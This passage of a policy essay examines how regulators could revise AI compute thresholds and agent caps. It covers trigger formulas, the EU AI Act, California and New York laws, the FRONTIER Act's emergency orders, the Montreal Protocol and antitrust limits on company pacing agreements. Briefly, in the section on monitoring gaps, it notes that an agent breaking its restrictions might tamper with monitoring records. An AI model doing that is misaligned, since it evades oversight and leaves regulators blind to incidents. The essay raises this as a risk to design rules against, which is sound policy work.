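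Erben and colleagues compare scheduled reviews with continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. A schedule gives everyone time to consult, but developers can time their projects and disclosures around it. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment because a permanent staff builds up expertise and can respond to a breakthrough when it happens. Developers would, however, be less certain about when their obligations might change. To reduce this uncertainty, Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of where the threshold is likely to go, and they mention a minimum period between changes as another safeguard.

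A review deadline may be useful even for a permanent body, because agencies put reviews off. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a 2021 survey of US federal agencies by Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, in which agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All of them said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and more often when the underlying science was changing. However, the agencies were judging their own work, and the survey did not identify the best interval.

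Reviewing a rule achieves little if nobody has collected new evidence. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen made an initial survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation. They used the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes in which an agency took steps to produce new knowledge and revised its rules in response, and they found few examples.

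The limit on fine particles in the air is one of the best American examples of regular review, but it has changed slowly. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. After the agency set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, Congress also paid for a research programme on their effects. The agency still took 15 years to lower the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12, in 2012, and another 12 years to lower it to 9, in 2024. An AI regulator that needs a decision every quarter would have to make each review much smaller, for instance by settling the method in advance and arguing only about the new data.

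### Signposts and triggers

Some events require a response before the next review. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to prepare for them, developed for problems such as water management in the Rhine delta. Planners first work out each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives. A dike, for example, is no longer high enough once the sea has risen by a certain amount. Nobody knows when that will happen, but planners can decide beforehand which policy should come next and identify which choices would rule out later ones.

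They then choose signposts, the measurements to watch, and triggers, the values at which someone must act. A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because a new dike takes years to build. For a quantity that doubles every d months, and a response that takes L months,

trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose a developer's safeguards are adequate for models that can complete tasks of up to 40 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. If the regulator can measure the change and respond within two months, it should act when models can complete 28-hour tasks. If the response takes six months, it should act at 14 hours. A regulator with a slow procedure therefore has to intervene earlier and on weaker evidence, which is a disadvantage for developers as well as the public.

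### Three triggers for the invented developer

In the invented case with a cap of 12,000 agents, the regulator expects 12 serious incidents a quarter, and monitoring should catch about 7 of them.

The regulator could lower the cap to 10,000 agents as soon as monitoring catches 13 incidents in one quarter, then hold a full review within two weeks. If incidents are independent and nothing has changed, chance alone would set off this trigger in about 3% of quarters, or once in eight years. If the true number of incidents had doubled to 24, the trigger would be met in 68% of quarters. Lowering the trigger to 11 catches would raise that to 85%, but it would also cause a false alarm about every two years. The better choice depends on how harmful two unnecessary weeks at the lower cap would be. A single very severe incident should also be enough to act.

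The trigger for loosening should be slower. The regulator could promise to decide on a higher cap within 30 days if the monitoring catches no more than 3 incidents in each of two successive quarters, and a test with planted incidents shows that it still catches at least 60%. Without that test, the developer could earn a higher cap by letting its monitoring get worse. If the true number of incidents were still 12 a quarter, the developer would meet the incident condition by chance only about once in 200 attempts. If it had fallen to 4, the developer would meet it 61% of the time. The cap should not rise automatically, because incident counts are weak evidence about rare and severe harms, but a deadline protects the developer from a regulator who keeps postponing the decision.

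Loss of monitoring data needs its own trigger, because a regulator can't see incidents without data. Here the rule could require the developer to freeze the number of agents and postpone any change of model once records are missing for more than 5% of agents for three days. If the gap lasted two weeks, the cap would return to 10,000. A 5% gap hides few incidents if the missing records are a random sample, but an agent that breaks its restrictions may also interfere with the records. The rule should apply even when the developer is not to blame, because the regulator lacks the same information either way, though any penalty can depend on fault.

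### Thresholds in laws already passed

No AI law in force in Europe or the United States contains triggers like these. The power to change a threshold is also often separate from the power to stop a model.

In the European Union, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to the law-journal article, the Act's preamble lists improvements in algorithms as a reason for adjustment. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a form of regulation it adopts itself after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Frontier training compute would roughly double during a six-month wait.

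The Commission can act faster on a single model. It may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months and can challenge the decision in the EU courts. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is the closest European law comes to a power to impose a cap, but it may not cover a dangerous training run. The Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before release, according to a summary of an analysis by the competition lawyer Stijn Huijts.

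Lowering the European threshold would also bring in old models that have become unremarkable. Erben and colleagues therefore regard a reduction as a last resort, and note that it might need an extra condition such as a development date. They would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which at present growth rates means raising it regularly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider comments from industry and academics, whether outsiders can verify the measure, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. The department can only recommend changes,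 and an ordinary bill that followed the first report would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year later.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its compute threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will report on large developers every year. The statute sets the threshold, so the legislature must either change it or delegate the power to do so.

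### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed provisions on changing limits of any federal bill pending in December 2026. It starts from the same 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the number by regulation after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and would have to review the number at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

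However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold. This seems inconsistent with the bill's criteria, under which the threshold is supposed to cover models that present catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient algorithms. Efficiency gains can make a model below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, but Congress would have to pass a new law to include it.

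Section 8 contains a separate power that is much faster. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident of certain kinds. The procedure has several steps:

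1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the evidence, carry the burden of proof and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A developer who applies on the tenth day may get its answer on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order.
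4. A final order requires a full written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

The developer could also ask at any time for the order to be lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. But until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a mistaken provisional order could stop a developer for six weeks with no ordinary appeal outside the department that issued it. A developer that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

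These time limits are a good model for an early trigger, but the standard is too high for most revisions of a cap. In the invented case, 13 break-ins in a quarter would justify a lower limit long before anyone could show an imminent danger to 50 people. The bill would also make section 8 the only way a federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A law that introduced a revisable cap would have to state how the two powers interact.

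| Power | Who may change what | On what record | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technological developments, after consulting national experts | Three to six months after adoption | EU courts |
| California's SB 53, in force | The legislature may change the definitions | A yearly report from the Department of Technology | Normally the January after a bill passes | Only a challenge to the statute itself |
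| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The legislature may change the threshold, unless it delegates the power | Whatever the legislature considers | The time a bill takes | Only a challenge to the statute itself |
| FRONTIER Act threshold, proposed | The Under Secretary may raise it | Catastrophic risk, efficiency and cost, after public comment | At least 180 days after the final rule | Courts, under general administrative law |
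| FRONTIER Act emergency order, proposed | The Secretary of Commerce may restrict a particular model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At once | A hearing within the department, then the federal courts |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

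Earlier federal bills would have left the decision to Congress. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. A later bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution passed by both houses could have put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Elected politicians would be responsible for every change, but a busy or divided Congress could leave an outdated definition in place by not voting.

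### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

A cap that countries agree on by treaty is harder to change, because an amendment normally binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, members can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. An adjustment binds every member without fresh ratification, but adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

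An adjustment starts with expert panels, which assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A member that wants a change must have its proposal circulated at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other members. The decision takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it.

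The original Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They could hardly have moved so quickly if every member had needed to ratify each new deadline.

A treaty on AI could make the same division. Members could lower an agreed compute cap by a qualified majority, and use a full amendment to add a new kind of limit, such as a cap on inference. The double majority would also stop a bloc of countries without frontier developers from imposing a cap on those that have them, or the reverse. But the Montreal timetable is far too slow. Six months' notice and six months' delay add up to a year, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time. The Montreal negotiators also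 had advantages that AI negotiators would lack. They could count tonnes of CFCs, and manufacturers were developing substitutes, so a tighter limit did not mean giving up refrigeration.

### Agreements between companies

Companies could revise a shared limit much faster than any of these bodies, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. According to the American law firm Holland & Knight, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

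A court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court saw it as nothing more than that, the firm thinks even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to persuade the court to uphold it. The agreement would be more likely to survive if companies invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. But that arrangement would remove the common limit, which was the purpose of the proposal.

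The rule of reason offers less protection than it may seem to. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, a society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot legally defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who say that racing is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

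Existing exemptions for joint research cover only part of what the companies want to do. Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver, but Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Mondaq reports that he warned this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep smaller rivals out. European competition law raises similar questions, though Huijts thinks it may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they do not stop new companies from entering the market or growing.

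When competitors set a limit together, changing it every quarter adds to their antitrust risk, because each revision is a new agreement. Companies run much less risk if a public authority sets the limit and each of them complies separately. Decisions that a company makes alone, such as OpenAI's pauses, involve no agreement, and hosting outside evaluators requires no coordination with competitors. If Congress grants an antitrust waiver, it could limit the waiver to agreements that an agency has approved, publish their terms and make them expire, so that companies have to show again that the limit serves safety.

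### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or uses more than a certain amount of compute for it, instead of basing coverage on a property of the model. In their view, a threshold for a single model goes out of date quickly and is hard for an agency to keep correcting. Developers also combine several models with other software, so much of the capability may come from outside the model that the threshold covers.

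Some risks do not belong to any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the danger that an employee sabotages a safety system. They point to finance and insurance, where American regulators have long supervised companies rather than individual products because the products change too fast. A US regulator would oversee only five to ten AI companies, so it could get to know each one.

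The obvious gap is a small company that builds a dangerous model, perhaps by using an efficient new method, distilling a larger model or specialising in biology. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by combining a compute test with a financial one. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and notify the government of critical incidents. Only developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also need a safety framework and yearly audits. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. At $100 million each, a company could have paid for nine such runs in three years and stayed below the spending threshold, if it spent little on anything else.

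A revisable cap would benefit mainly because the list of covered companies would need fewer corrections. A spending threshold would still have to be updated as prices change, but prices change more slowly than algorithms. The cap itself would go out of date as fast as before, because the regulator would still have to decide how much a covered company may train or deploy. The two approaches work well together if the law uses company size to decide whom to supervise and also lets the regulator include a smaller developer when tests show that its model is dangerous.

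### Speed, predictability and due process

Developers want to know the rules before they commit money and to have a hearing before an official stops their work, but both take time. During the FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay alone, a quantity that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold. But a regulator who could change any limit overnight would make long projects very risky, and could use the power against a company for political reasons. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards such as public comment, judicial review, advisory boards and an internal inspector general, but accept that the rules also need some flexibility.

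American law already lets agencies skip the public comment period when they have good cause, though opponents may then challenge the rule in court. The law-journal article suggests that Congress could also authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. Congress would have to grant any such power clearly, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

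The regulator can save more time by settling in advance, in one yearly proceeding, the range within which the cap may move, which data count and what triggers a change. When a trigger is met, a hearing then only has to decide whether the data are correct, which it can do in days. This gives the developer less chance to argue that its case is special, so a reduction made this way should lapse after perhaps 45 days unless the regulator confirms it through a fuller procedure. An increase can go through that fuller procedure from the start, because the developer can work under the old cap in the meantime.

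Training runs that have already begun need their own rule. A large run takes about two to six months, so a reduction in the limit with a month's notice could take effect halfway through one. If the regulator exempts every planned run, developers will exaggerate how many they have planned. Erben and colleagues identify a point between a few days and two weeks before training when the developer has fixed the design and committed the chips. An ordinary reduction could exempt runs that have passed this point and that the developer has already reported, but an emergency order would apply to them too.

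Making rules uniform can also make them slower to revise. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard because differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the training compute of the largest runs doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. If Congress takes the power to revise limits away from the states, it needs to give a federal agency the authority and staff to revise them much more often than every two years.
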